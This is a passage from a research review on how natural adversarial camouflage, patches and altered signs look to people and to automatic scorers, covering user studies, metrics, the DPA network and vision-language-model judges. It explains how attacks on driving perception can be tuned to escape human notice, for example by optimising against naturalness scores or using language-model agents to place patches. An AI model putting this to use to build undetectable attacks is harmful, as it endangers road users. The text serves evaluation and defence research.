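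The researchers recruited 126 people on a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each person looked at an image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The screen then went dark, and the person rated the image from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). Each person rated 320 images in at most 35 minutes. Each image received 15 ratings, and at least ten remained after quality checks. The average of the remaining ratings is the image's mean opinion score (MOS).

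The table shows the average score for each condition and how often a classifier still recognised the vehicle, as a measure of the attack's strength.

| Car | Mean opinion score | Points below a clean car | Points below a painted car | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.93 | – | – | 77.3% |
| Harmless painting | 2.85 | 1.08 | – | 66.8% |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 38.3% |
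| UPC | 2.48 | 1.45 | 0.37 | 41.7% |
| AdvCam | 2.44 | 1.49 | 0.41 | 40.8% |
| DAS | 2.30 | 1.63 | 0.55 | 35.9% |
| CAMOU | 2.13 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 41.7% |

Li and colleagues stress the gap between the average scores of the best attack (2.77) and the clean car (3.93), and conclude that the attacks look far less natural than ordinary images. Their text gives only these two averages. The other scores appear under sample images, but they are probably averages too, since the two quoted in the text also appear there.

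The painted car is a fairer comparison than the clean car. A harmless painting alone lowered a car's rating by 1.08 points, which is 93% of the gap between MeshAdv and a clean car, and 60% of the gap for CAMOU, the lowest-rated attack. The raters objected mostly to pictures and patterns on cars in general, and only a little more to the adversarial ones.

The paintings themselves were rather odd. They showed cats, dogs, birds, flowers, a smiling face, Pikachu and Hello Kitty. They match UPC, AdvCam and DAS well, because those attacks used the same kinds of picture, but few cars on the road look like this. An advertising wrap or a two-colour paint job, neither of which was tested, might have scored higher and left a wider gap.

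MeshAdv looked the most natural of the five attacks and cut the classifier's accuracy by 39 percentage points, more than any other attack except DAS. CAMOU looked the least natural and was no stronger than UPC. Five attacks are too few to establish a pattern, and across the whole dataset Li and colleagues found that stronger attacks generally looked less natural. There were exceptions, such as viewing conditions that made an attack both more effective and more natural.

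### What the raters were told

The raters judged more than naturalness, because the instructions asked whether each picture was "natural and beautiful" in a physical setting and the labels, from "bad" to "excellent", are those of a quality scale. An ugly but ordinary car would lose points on such a scale, and so might a car with a cartoon character on the door. Some of the 1.08 points that the painted cars lost may therefore reflect taste, as may some of the points that the attacks lost.

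The raters also disagreed a good deal. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images. It was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after they removed the ratings least consistent with the rest. Removing such ratings raises agreement almost automatically, so 0.22 is the better guide to how much people differ.

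Averaging makes up for much of this disagreement. If $r$ is the correlation for single ratings, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r} .$$

With $r = 0.34$ and ten raters, this gives 0.84, and with $r = 0.22$ and fifteen raters it gives 0.81. If the published figures refer to single ratings, the scores are a fairly stable measure of what a group of students thinks, but they predict any one person's opinion poorly. This matters because a car passes only a few people at a time.

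The mix of images may also have affected the results. Five of the seven conditions were attacks, so about 71% of the images showed a car with an adversarial pattern and 14% showed a plain one. A typical participant saw nearly 230 attacked cars in half an hour. People who see that many may get used to them or become quicker to spot them, and either way they would react differently from someone who sees one such car in a year.

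### Distance, angle, light and picture

Attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. The viewing angle also made a difference, but whether the scene was a crossroads or a car park made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues could raise an attack's naturalness by up to 34.73% by changing only the conditions. The best attack's average score was 30% higher than the worst's, so viewing conditions can matter as much as the choice of attack.

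The tested distances were 5, 8 and 10 metres, all shorter than the roughly 15 metres a car needs to stop from 30 mph. A driver approaching a stationary camouflaged vehicle would have to react from further away than any of the rated views, so if the trend continues beyond 10 metres, the scores understate how natural the attacks look at the distance where the driver must react.

The main paper lists eight pitch angles and four yaw angles, while the supplement lists four pitch angles and eight yaw angles, so the labels seem to be swapped in one of them. In the supplement, pitch runs from 22.5 to 90 degrees, and the classifier failed on every clean car at 90 degrees, which suggests that 90 degrees is a view from directly overhead. If so, every image shows the car from above at an angle of at least 22.5 degrees, and few drivers ever see another car that way from ten metres.

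The choice of picture had a smaller effect. Cats scored best. Scores rose by 8.09% when a cat replaced the bird in UPC, 6.01% when it replaced Pikachu in AdvCam, and 5.04% when it replaced the smiling face in DAS.

A further test with 28 people shows why a natural picture does not guarantee a natural attack. Half compared pairs of pictures and chose the one that would look more natural on a car, and they preferred the cat, the dog and Pikachu. The other half chose the more natural picture without a car in mind, and they preferred the flower, the bird and the cat. In the interviews, the car group talked more about what the pictures meant, and the other group more about their structure. By the survey's count, 11 of the 20 papers that claimed naturalness or stealth had argued that their attack closely imitated a natural image. The test result undercuts that argument, because an image can seem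 natural on its own and out of place on a car door.

Viewing conditions also changed how the attacks ranked. UPC scored slightly higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at ten metres and at two of the viewing angles. Researchers who tested only those views would have reported the opposite ranking, even with the same raters and instructions. Li and colleagues say that no earlier study had reported this problem. Researchers could also easily make a new attack score better, deliberately or by accident, by choosing views that suit it.

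As a remedy, they propose rating ten images of each pattern, taken from a fixed set of angles at five metres. They use a single distance on the grounds that distance does not change the ranking, but this is hard to reconcile with the reversal they found at ten metres.

### Where people looked

In the eye-tracking data, people rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated in one place and when more of it fell on the vehicle. Li and colleagues measured concentration by the spread of the gaze map, which shows where viewers' eyes rested, and attention to the vehicle by how much the map overlapped with the car.

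Conspicuousness partly means drawing the eye, so these correlations are the closest PAN comes to measuring it. A strange pattern may hold people's gaze, or people who happen to look closely may find more to dislike, and the correlations do not show which. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make a pattern seem more natural by steering people's eyes away from it, but they did not test this. DAS is meant to escape human attention, but people looked at it much as they looked at the other attacks.

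The researchers discarded 27.58% of the gaze recordings, some because of equipment trouble or inattentive participants, and others because the participant had looked at too small an area. The last group showed the most concentrated gaze, and concentration was one of the two quantities under study, so removing those recordings could have weakened or distorted the correlation.

### From a low rating to a noticed attack

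Li and colleagues assume that people easily detect unnatural attacks. Their ratings cannot show that a low naturalness score means a high chance of detection, because nobody in the study had to find anything. Participants saw a full-screen image with the car as its subject and were told to judge the car's appearance. They did not have to say whether something was wrong or what they would do about it.

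The painted cars show how weak the link is. Although they contained no attack, they scored below the middle of the scale on average, as the attacks did. Suppose individual ratings are normally distributed around the averages with a standard deviation of one point, an invented but plausible figure. A random rating of a MeshAdv car would then fall below a random rating of a painted car 52% of the time, barely above chance. For CAMOU, the figure would be 69%. Against a clean car, the figure for MeshAdv would be 79%, so an experiment without painted cars would make the attack seem much easier to recognise than it is.

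The study's scores could exaggerate how readily drivers notice a pattern, because the raters gave each image their full attention for 2.5 seconds and a driver may not. They could also understate it, since a still image lacks movement and a driver following a camouflaged van may see it for minutes. The raters were also young and came from one campus. Older drivers may see less detail, while a traffic officer or a car enthusiast may know better what belongs on a vehicle.

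### Four studies that asked other questions

Some attack developers have asked people questions closer to what matters on a road. Cao and colleagues asked about the reshaped traffic cone that both camera and lidar fail to detect, and Ma and colleagues asked about DiffSign, the pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs. In *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, a follow-up to the Dirty Road Patch attack, Sato, Shen and colleagues asked people whether they would take over from the automated system. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested patches meant to be invisible.

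| Study | Participants | Question | Answer for the attack | Answer for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 105 | Is this a valid traffic cone? | About 60% yes | About 60% yes for a normal cone, fewer for broken ones |
| Sato and colleagues | 100 | Would you take over? | Under 15% yes, for the two subtler versions with time to react | Similar for a plain road patch |
| Ma and colleagues | 121 | Is there a real stop sign here? | 21% yes | 90% yes for a real sign |
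| Ma and colleagues | 121 | Is this image likely to appear in daily life? | 41% yes | No harmless image |
| Dutta and Zhang | 28 | Which image of the pair is adversarial? | 4.2% correct | 94.5% correct for an older type of patch |

All of this evidence, like the main PAN dataset, comes from digital images. Li and colleagues, however, later also collected ratings of photographs of a toy car. Cao and colleagues rendered their cones into photographs of real roads, and Sato and colleagues inserted their patches into frames from a recorded drive. Ma and colleagues describe their material only as generated images, and Dutta and Zhang altered image files. Printing might have shifted the colours, left visible edges or made the surface shine, and any of these could make an artefact easier to notice.

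Cao and colleagues, who tested traffic cones, had the best set of controls. They showed people a normal cone, an adversarial cone, and two cones with broken shapes that the perception system still detected. All the participants had driving experience. When asked which cone had the most anomalous shape, they chose the adversarial one least often. The most popular answers were one of the broken cones and "no anomaly". The attack was limited in how far it could move the cone's surface, which seems to have kept the shape within what people accept as ordinary wear.

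However, about 40% of the participants rejected even the normal cone. Cao and colleagues suspect that its colour and shading did not match the photograph. If people were reacting to poor rendering, that could have hidden a real difference between the normal and adversarial shapes.

The question also leaves out part of the danger. This attack makes the car miss a cone in its lane. The driver can see the cone whether or not it looks normal, but a normal-looking cone gives the driver no reason to suspect that the car has not detected it. A driver who is watching the road may still brake for it.

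In their study of the road patch, Sato and colleagues came closest to asking about a driver's decision. They told people to imagine that the car was steering itself and showed them the road at five moments, from three seconds to one second before the attack succeeded. At each moment, people said whether they would take over. The researchers described the study as a survey about road surfaces and did not mention security. Most participants (79%) had used an automated lane-centring system.

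The researchers assume that a driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react. At 2.5 and 3 seconds before the attack succeeded, fewer than 20% of participants would have taken over, even with the most visible version of the patch. At one second before, when the patch began to affect the steering, the share for that version was still below 25%, and a driver would have had too little time to react.

These figures probably mean that most people saw the patch but took it for a dirty piece of road and did not think it called for action. Sato and colleagues describe the white marks on the most visible version as dense and prominent. If so, the study measured suspicion and intention rather than perception. The plain patch is a useful control, but it was clean, so the study did not compare the attack with ordinary dirt or a badly repaired road.

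The researchers probably lowered the takeover rates by accepting only people who said they would not take over on the same stretch of road without a patch. This removed careless answers but also the most cautious drivers. On the other hand, asking participants five times in a row whether they would take over may have suggested that something was wrong. Sato and colleagues expect lower rates in practice because the inserted patches looked somewhat artificial. But a still image cannot show the car starting to drift, as a real one would.

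An attack like DiffSign must use a picture that people neither mistake for a real sign nor find out of place. DiffSign did well on the first requirement, since only 21% of people saw a real stop sign. The appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues, which has a garish pattern, did equally well on that requirement.

The second result is harder to interpret. DiffSign's 41% was well above the 12% for the attack by Zhao and colleagues and the 18% for NDD, an earlier attack that also used an image generator. But Ma and colleagues did not report how many people thought a harmless mural, logo or advertisement was likely to appear in daily life. DiffSign would pass for street art if the figure for an unusual mural were 45%, but would look strange to most people if it were 90%. A version of NDD that still contained the word "STOP" scored highest, at 63%, and 68% of people took it for a real sign. This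 suggests that pictures scored higher partly because they looked like real signs, which an appearing attack is supposed to avoid.

Of these studies, only Dutta and Zhang's asked people to find the attack. To hide a patch, their method looks for a textured part of the image, where the eye is less sensitive, and changes the brightness of the pixels while trying to keep their basic colour. Each participant saw 20 pairs, each with a clean image and an altered copy. They were asked which image was adversarial and could also answer "both" or "neither". Half the pairs used patches made with this method, and half used patches that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255.

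The conditions favoured detection because the participants all had a background in machine learning, 82% knew about adversarial examples, and they saw the original next to the altered copy. They still identified only about 12 of 280 new patches, compared with about 265 of 280 older ones. This is good evidence that the change was imperceptible on a screen, which is a much stronger property than naturalness.

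This research is weak evidence about roads, because the images were everyday photographs and faces, and the software computed each patch for one particular image. A roadside patch would have to work on thousands of different frames. Dutta and Zhang report that printed patches fooled a classifier about 70% of the time, but the people in their study judged the digital versions, so it remains untested whether a printed patch could fool a classifier without people noticing it.

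### What a sound study would need

The most useful addition to these studies would be harmless oddities: painted vans, faded signs, stickers, patched asphalt and dented cones. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether people react to the attack or to anything unusual. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such judgements, separates the two with the measure

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) .$$

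Here $H$ is the share of people who call the attack abnormal and $F$ is the share who say the same of a harmless object. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A $d'$ of zero means that people cannot tell the two apart. In these invented results, the same reaction to an attack has two quite different meanings:

| Study | Attack called abnormal | Harmless oddity called abnormal | $d'$ |
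|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| B | 40% | 38% | 0.05 |

About 40% of people rejected both the adversarial and the normal traffic cone, which suggests they were wary of unusual objects rather than noticing something specific to the attack.

*FlyTrap* (2025), a study from outside driving, shows how to choose such controls. It concerns an umbrella whose pattern misleads cameras that follow a person. In its user study, 200 participants saw this umbrella and eight ordinary ones from shops, and 10 picked it as the most suspicious. About 22 would have picked it if everyone had chosen at random. Most of those 10 found the pattern unusual and did not suspect a crime. *FlyTrap* concludes that the other 95% did not find the umbrella suspicious, but people who chose a different one may have distrusted this one too.

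The question researchers ask should match the claim they are testing. To test conspicuousness, they should show a whole street scene and ask what people noticed before mentioning any object. To test suspicion, they can point to the artefact and ask people to explain it. People who explain it as vandalism, advertising or an attempt to confuse cars might all give it the same naturalness score. Each participant can give only one unprompted answer, because the first question about an odd object prompts them to look for more. A design in which everyone judges 320 images therefore cannot measure spontaneous noticing.

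Researchers should also show participants photographs or video of the printed artefact, taken at the distances and in the lighting in which they measured the attack's success. Otherwise, the version that fools the model may not be the version that people fail to notice. The participants should include drivers of different ages and, if the claim is that somebody will remove the artefact, road maintenance workers.

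Showing that an attack is no more noticeable than a harmless object requires many participants. If separate groups of 100 people judge the two, and about 15% of each group react, the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. An attack that alarmed 20% of drivers could easily appear no worse than a plain road patch that alarmed 13%. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 1,100 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as took part in the largest driving study described here.

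## Scoring naturalness by computer

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues paid their participants almost $1,900 in total to rate the images in PAN, and every new attack would need new ratings. An attacker's software may also try thousands of versions of a pattern, far more than anyone could rate. Researchers therefore want a program that predicts the score people would give an image. Many attack papers report automatic scores, but most of these measure similarity between images rather than naturalness.

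### Pixel distance, SSIM and LPIPS

The simplest scores subtract an original image $x$ from the altered one $x'$, pixel by pixel. The most common version, the L2 distance, is the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} .$$

This sum ignores where the changes are. For example, suppose a grey image has 80 by 80 pixels, all with a brightness of 128. In one altered version, a square of four pixels is 80 levels brighter. In another, every pixel is two levels brighter. Both versions have an L2 distance of 160 from the original, because $4 \times 80^2$ and $6{,}400 \times 2^2$ both equal 25,600. But the first has a visible dot, while the second looks the same as the original.

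| Measure | Bright dot | Faint overall change |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 160 | 160 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 320 | 12,800 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 80 | 2 |
| SSIM, averaged over the image | 0.991 | 0.9999 |

Other pixel distances give conflicting results. The faint change is 40 times as large as the dot under L1 but one-fortieth as large under L∞.

SSIM compares the images one small window at a time:

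$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ measures whether light and dark fall in the same places in both images. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. With separate windows of 8 by 8 pixels, the window containing the dot scores 0.13 and the other 99 score 1, so the average is 0.991. SSIM ranks the two changes correctly, but a small, conspicuous mark barely lowers the average.

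LPIPS runs two images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them, so a lower score means a closer match. Its designers weighted the features to match people's judgements of which of two distorted images was closer to an original.

All three measures need an original, but there is rarely a second photograph of a painted van that differs only in the paint. Even with an original, similarity is a poor guide to naturalness. A blue car looks as natural as a red one, although almost every pixel of the bodywork differs. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated signs with computer-generated damage almost as natural as real signs, even though damage makes a sign look less like a clean one.

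Some researchers design measures for particular flaws instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on attacking robots, measures how abruptly colour changes at a patch's edge and how much variation there is within the patch. A smooth pink blob with soft edges would score well on both measures but still look strange on a road.

### The Dual Prior Alignment network

Li and colleagues built the Dual Prior Alignment network, or DPA, to score a single image without an original to compare it with. ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, first turns the image $x$ into a list of 1,000 numbers, $f(x)$. DPA also stores a prototype $z_\ell$ for each rating level $\ell$ from 1 to 5. Each prototype is another list of 1,000 numbers, random at first and adjusted during training. Some raters said in interviews that they had formed a vague idea of what each level meant, and the prototypes imitate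 those ideas.

The network then compares the image with each prototype using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A softmax turns the five similarities into probabilities, and the predicted score is the average level, weighted by those probabilities:

$$c_\ell = \frac{f(x)\cdot z_\ell}{\|f(x)\|\,\|z_\ell\|}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{e^{c_\ell}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{c_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, p_\ell .$$

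Here is an invented image that ten people have rated:

| Level | Cosine similarity | $e^{c_\ell}$ | Predicted probability | Share of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad) | −0.2 | 0.82 | 12.6% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 20.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 34.3% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 23.0% | 10% |
| 5 (excellent) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 9.3% | 10% |

The predicted score is 2.96, and the mean opinion score is 2.80. Training reduces the squared difference between them, $\mathcal{L}_S$, which is 0.02 here.

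A second loss compares the predicted probabilities with the full distribution of human ratings, $r_\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell \log\frac{p_\ell}{r_\ell} .$$

This loss distinguishes a car that everyone rates 3 from one that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 5. In the example it is 0.085, mostly because the network gives level 4 too much probability. As printed, the formula becomes infinite whenever a level has no ratings. With only 10 to 15 ratings per image, that must happen often, so a working version needs some smoothing.

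The third loss concerns where the network "looks". Li and colleagues found that other scoring networks often relied on irrelevant background details. To correct this, they compute an attention map with a modified form of Grad-CAM, a method that traces a network's output back to the parts of the image that influenced it. At position $(i,j)$, the map is essentially

$$\mathcal{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, \frac{\partial p_\ell}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \|\mathcal{A} - \mathcal{S}\|_F^2 .$$

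$A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ at that position, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $Z$ scales the result. $\mathcal{S}$ is the map of where people looked, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ adds up the squared differences between the two maps. The weight $p_\ell$ corrects a bias in ordinary Grad-CAM, which would count level 5 five times as heavily as level 1.

Suppose, on a very coarse map, that people spent 70% of their gaze on the painted door, 20% on the rest of the car and 10% on the background, while the network's attention was split 20%, 10% and 70%. The loss is $0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.62$. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, the total for this image is

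$$\mathcal{L}_S + 8\,\mathcal{L}_R + 3\,\mathcal{L}_A \approx 0.02 + 0.68 + 1.86 = 2.56 ,$$

so the next adjustment would mostly move the network's attention from the background to the door.

### A limit in the printed formula

The cosines run only from −1 to 1, which keeps DPA from using the whole rating scale. The highest score requires a cosine of 1 for level 5 and −1 for the other four:

$$\hat{y}_{\max} = \frac{5e + (1+2+3+4)\,e^{-1}}{e + 4e^{-1}} \approx 4.12 .$$

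Also raising the cosine for level 4 would reduce the score to 4.08, because 4 is below the average already reached. By symmetry, the lowest possible score is 1.88. No single set of prototypes can produce both extremes, because the prototypes for levels 1 and 2 must coincide for the highest score and be opposites for the lowest. Any one trained network therefore has an even narrower range.

Clean cars averaged 3.93 in PAN, close to the highest score DPA can give, and DPA could never correctly predict an average rating of 4.5. The usual remedy, which is missing from the printed formula, is to divide the cosines by a small constant, called a temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.1, scores could range almost from 1 to 5. The limit distorts the scores more than their order, and the main tests measure order.

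### How well the scores match people's ratings

Li and colleagues judged each method mainly by its rank correlation with the human scores:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_n d_n^2}{N(N^2-1)} ,$$

where $d_n$ is the difference between an image's two ranks and $N$ is the number of images. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The last column of the table translates each value into the share of random image pairs that the method would put in the right order, assuming that the scores roughly follow bell curves.

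| Method | Trained on PAN? | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | No | 0.106 | 54% |
| HyperIQA, an image-quality network | No | 0.164 | 55% |
| SSIM | No | 0.457 | 66% |
| Plain ResNet50 | Yes | 0.692 | 75% |
| HyperIQA | Yes | 0.725 | 77% |
| DPA | Yes | 0.750 | 78% |

The paper's headline figure, a 64% improvement, compares DPA with SSIM, which was not trained on PAN. The fair comparison is with HyperIQA trained on the same ratings, over which DPA gains 3.4%, or about one more pair in a hundred. Training on PAN more than quadrupled HyperIQA's correlation, so the ratings improved performance far more than DPA's network design did. DPA's lead over HyperIQA may even be due to chance, because with about 269 test images each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, twice the size of the lead.

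The two special losses seem to help. Adding either one to ResNet50 raised the correlation from 0.692 to about 0.71, and adding both raised it to 0.750. PAN's averages are reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.9, so there is still room for improvement.

SSIM's score of 0.457 may overstate how well it measures naturalness. If each image was compared with a clean car seen from the same viewpoint, every clean image would automatically get a perfect score, and people also rated clean cars highest. LPIPS did much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it relies on a neural network's features, which adversarial patterns can distort. E-LPIPS, a variant that randomly transforms the images to make the metric harder to fool, reached 0.399.

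A defender would mostly need to score attacks that the network has never seen. To test this, Li and colleagues trained DPA on six of the seven kinds of car and scored the seventh, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. The correlation fell from 0.750 to 0.547, so a good part of the higher figure evidently depended on having seen the same kinds of pattern in training. DPA still beat the best rival, plain ResNet50, which reached 0.493.

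### From the simulator to photographs

PAN-phys, a second dataset by Li and colleagues, contains 504 photographs of a toy car. Covering a full-sized car with each pattern would have been costly, so the researchers stuck paper prints on the toy and photographed it with a phone in three places in their laboratory. People rated the photographs in the same way as the simulated images.

DPA, still trained only on simulated cars, reached a correlation of 0.428, equivalent to ranking about 65% of pairs in the right order. HyperIQA reached 0.395 and SSIM 0.359, so DPA lost most of its large lead over SSIM. LPIPS and E-LPIPS had negative correlations.

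The toy car, the prints, the camera and the rooms all differed from the simulator, so the test cannot show which change made DPA perform worse. DPA might do better or worse on photographs of full-sized vehicles outdoors. For now, its score is a rough guide to how people would rate a simulated car, but a poor guide to how they would rate a photograph.

### Image generators and language models as judges

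PAN is still used as a benchmark; *AdvScene* (2026) cites it for its human ratings of naturalness. Newer automatic methods for scoring naturalness mostly come from outside driving research and use large models trained for other purposes.

One approach uses image generators, which learn what ordinary pictures look like. Many of them work by removing noise, so a researcher can add noise to an image and measure how badly the generator removes it. A large error suggests the image is implausible. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 image and video generators on faces with flipped eyes and mouths, and on rendered scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or light directions. The increase in error from the original to the altered image correlated with the drop in human ratings, at up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. The best generators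 beat standard image-quality scores.

However, the method needs both the altered and unaltered versions of an image. The error for a single image depends mostly on its content and complexity. Removing a shadow can even lower the error while making the scene less natural. A car's camera has no unaltered version to compare against, and Fukiage did not test attack patterns.

Another approach is to ask a vision-language model for a rating. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 346 people on six digital attacks that recolour or redraw ordinary photographs. Both rated the images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Rating nearly 3,000 images with the model would cost about $4.90, while a study with 50 people costs about $293.

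| Attack | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o ranked the six attacks much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two columns of averages. But it failed on AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot, and subtle attacks are where researchers most need reliable scores. It rated most of the AdvPP images as real, whereas people on average still leaned towards "modified".

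Conventional scores did worse. A combined ranking from eight of them put NCF first, although people found it the most obvious attack. The best of 15 measures that compare each image with its original rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

Models newer than GPT-4o may be better at scoring naturalness. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and human raters score altered logos, and both gave the same attack the highest average score. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would rank individual images as people do. The logos were also added digitally to existing pictures, not printed.

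### Screening for attacks

A naturalness score could flag vehicles or signs that look wrong so that a person can check them. But even a score that perfectly predicted human ratings would be weak at detecting attacks, because people rated harmless painted cars almost as low as some attacks.

The rarity of attacks makes this worse. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 carries an attack pattern, and a filter flags 90% of those vehicles and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 vehicles, it would flag nine attacks and about 5,000 harmless vehicles, so fewer than one in 500 flagged vehicles would carry an attack pattern.

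Screening makes more sense in research. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o as a first check before a study with people. If even GPT-4o rates an attack's pictures as obviously altered, the attack probably doesn't need 50 human raters. But a good score should not replace the human study, as the AdvPP results show.

### Optimising against the score

An attacker can also optimise a pattern for the same score. Li and colleagues added DPA's score, with a weight $\gamma$, to the loss of the camouflage attack DAS to steer the attack towards patterns with high DPA scores. Eleven new raters then judged the results. A weight of $\gamma = 1$ had no detectable effect. Higher weights raised the naturalness rating by 18.9% over the original DAS and made the attack 2.7% more effective. The naturalness rating rose by only 8.7% over the most natural-looking version of DAS without DPA.

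The test was small, and one of its two positive results is borderline. For $\gamma = 3$, the reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053, although the paper says the result met the 0.05 threshold. Still, the experiment shows that an imperfect score can help an attacker, who only has to find one pattern that people accept.

Asking people again was essential because optimising against a score tends to exploit its errors. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) warns that image-quality scores are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack, and that optimising an image for such a score can make it look worse. *SeamCam* (2026) reports a related problem with computer-generated camouflage. A generator trained to do well on an older score, CamOT, got inflated results on it, and the inflation became apparent only when the researchers applied a second score. Scores built on models trained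 to resist attacks are harder to fool, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) shows, but the robustness makes those models less accurate on ordinary images.

Language models can serve the same purpose without a gradient. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses three agents based on a multimodal language model to attack driving scenes. The first writes a description for an image generator, which draws a patch, and the second chooses where in the scene to put it. The third examines the result, including whether the patch fooled the detector and suits its surroundings, then accepts it or revises the request for another round.

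The second agent judges whether a patch fits its scene, which a score for the patch alone would miss. Xing and colleagues pasted the same patches at the same position in three scenes. In one they could pass for advertising boards, in another they hung in the sky, and in the third they sat oddly on the front of a building. A judge that sees the whole scene can reject the last two, which makes it more useful to both defenders and attackers. But once an attacker has used a model's approval to select patches, a high rating from a similar model is no longer independent evidence that people would accept them.

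## Whether drivers notice an attack and take over

A naturalness score, whether from people or software, does not predict what a driver will do. A driver facing an attack may look at the artefact, see that it is odd, expect the car to make a mistake, and act in time. Each step does not guarantee the next, and a driver can sometimes act without the earlier ones. When a car fails to slow for a stop sign altered with stickers, a driver watching the road may brake simply because there is a stop sign ahead. Another driver may notice the stickers but assume that the car has read the sign anyway.

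Waiting to see what the car does leaves little time. Suppose that a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, normally slows for a stop sign at 3 m/s². It starts braking about 30 metres before the line. If it has missed the sign, its failure to slow at that point is the first clue that its behaviour gives the driver. The driver can still stop at the line by braking hard at 6 m/s², but must start at least 15 metres before it. The time between those two points is

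$$t = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{normal}}} - \frac{1}{a_{\text{hard}}}\right) = \frac{13.4}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 1.1 \text{ seconds}.$$

Sato and colleagues assumed that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. By then, the car would already have crossed the line. Drivers therefore have a much better chance of taking over in time if they expect the car to make a mistake.

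### What people think the car can recognise

Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, analysed answers from 205 university students about two pictures of a stop sign. One was normal, and the other had a visible, multicoloured pattern computed with the RP2 method. The researchers did not mention tampering. The students rated their agreement with two statements about each picture, from 1 to 5:

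| Statement | Normal sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| I think this image shows a stop sign | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| I think current AI technology will classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

The students thought the pattern would cause the AI slightly more trouble than it caused them, but they still expected the AI to cope. Those who trusted the AI used in automated driving more also rated it higher on the altered sign. Students who said they understood AI well were no more sceptical about the altered sign than the rest.

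In a larger study, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166. They excluded people who had no driving licence, failed an attention check or appeared to have used software to complete the survey. The 88 images were 22 pictures of 11 kinds of road sign, each in four versions. These were the original, one with a visible attack pattern, one with an almost invisible pattern and one with scrambled pixels. The almost invisible pattern came from projected gradient descent, which repeats the one-step digital attack many times in small steps.

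| Version of the sign | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Almost invisible attack | 6.16 |
| Visible attack | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.54 |

These averages combine people's ratings of their own ability and of the AI's. Across all the images, people rated themselves 5.33 and the AI 5.18, and this gap did not vary detectably across the four versions. If the gap was constant, people rated the AI about 6.1 on visibly attacked signs.

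Participants gave scrambled signs low scores, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. But every statement named the sign correctly, which may have encouraged agreement. Each person also gave 176 ratings in a session that averaged 55 minutes, and tired participants may have stopped paying attention to small differences. Fatigue could explain why the visible pattern made no difference here, although the pattern had lowered the students' confidence in the AI by 0.35 points on a shorter scale.

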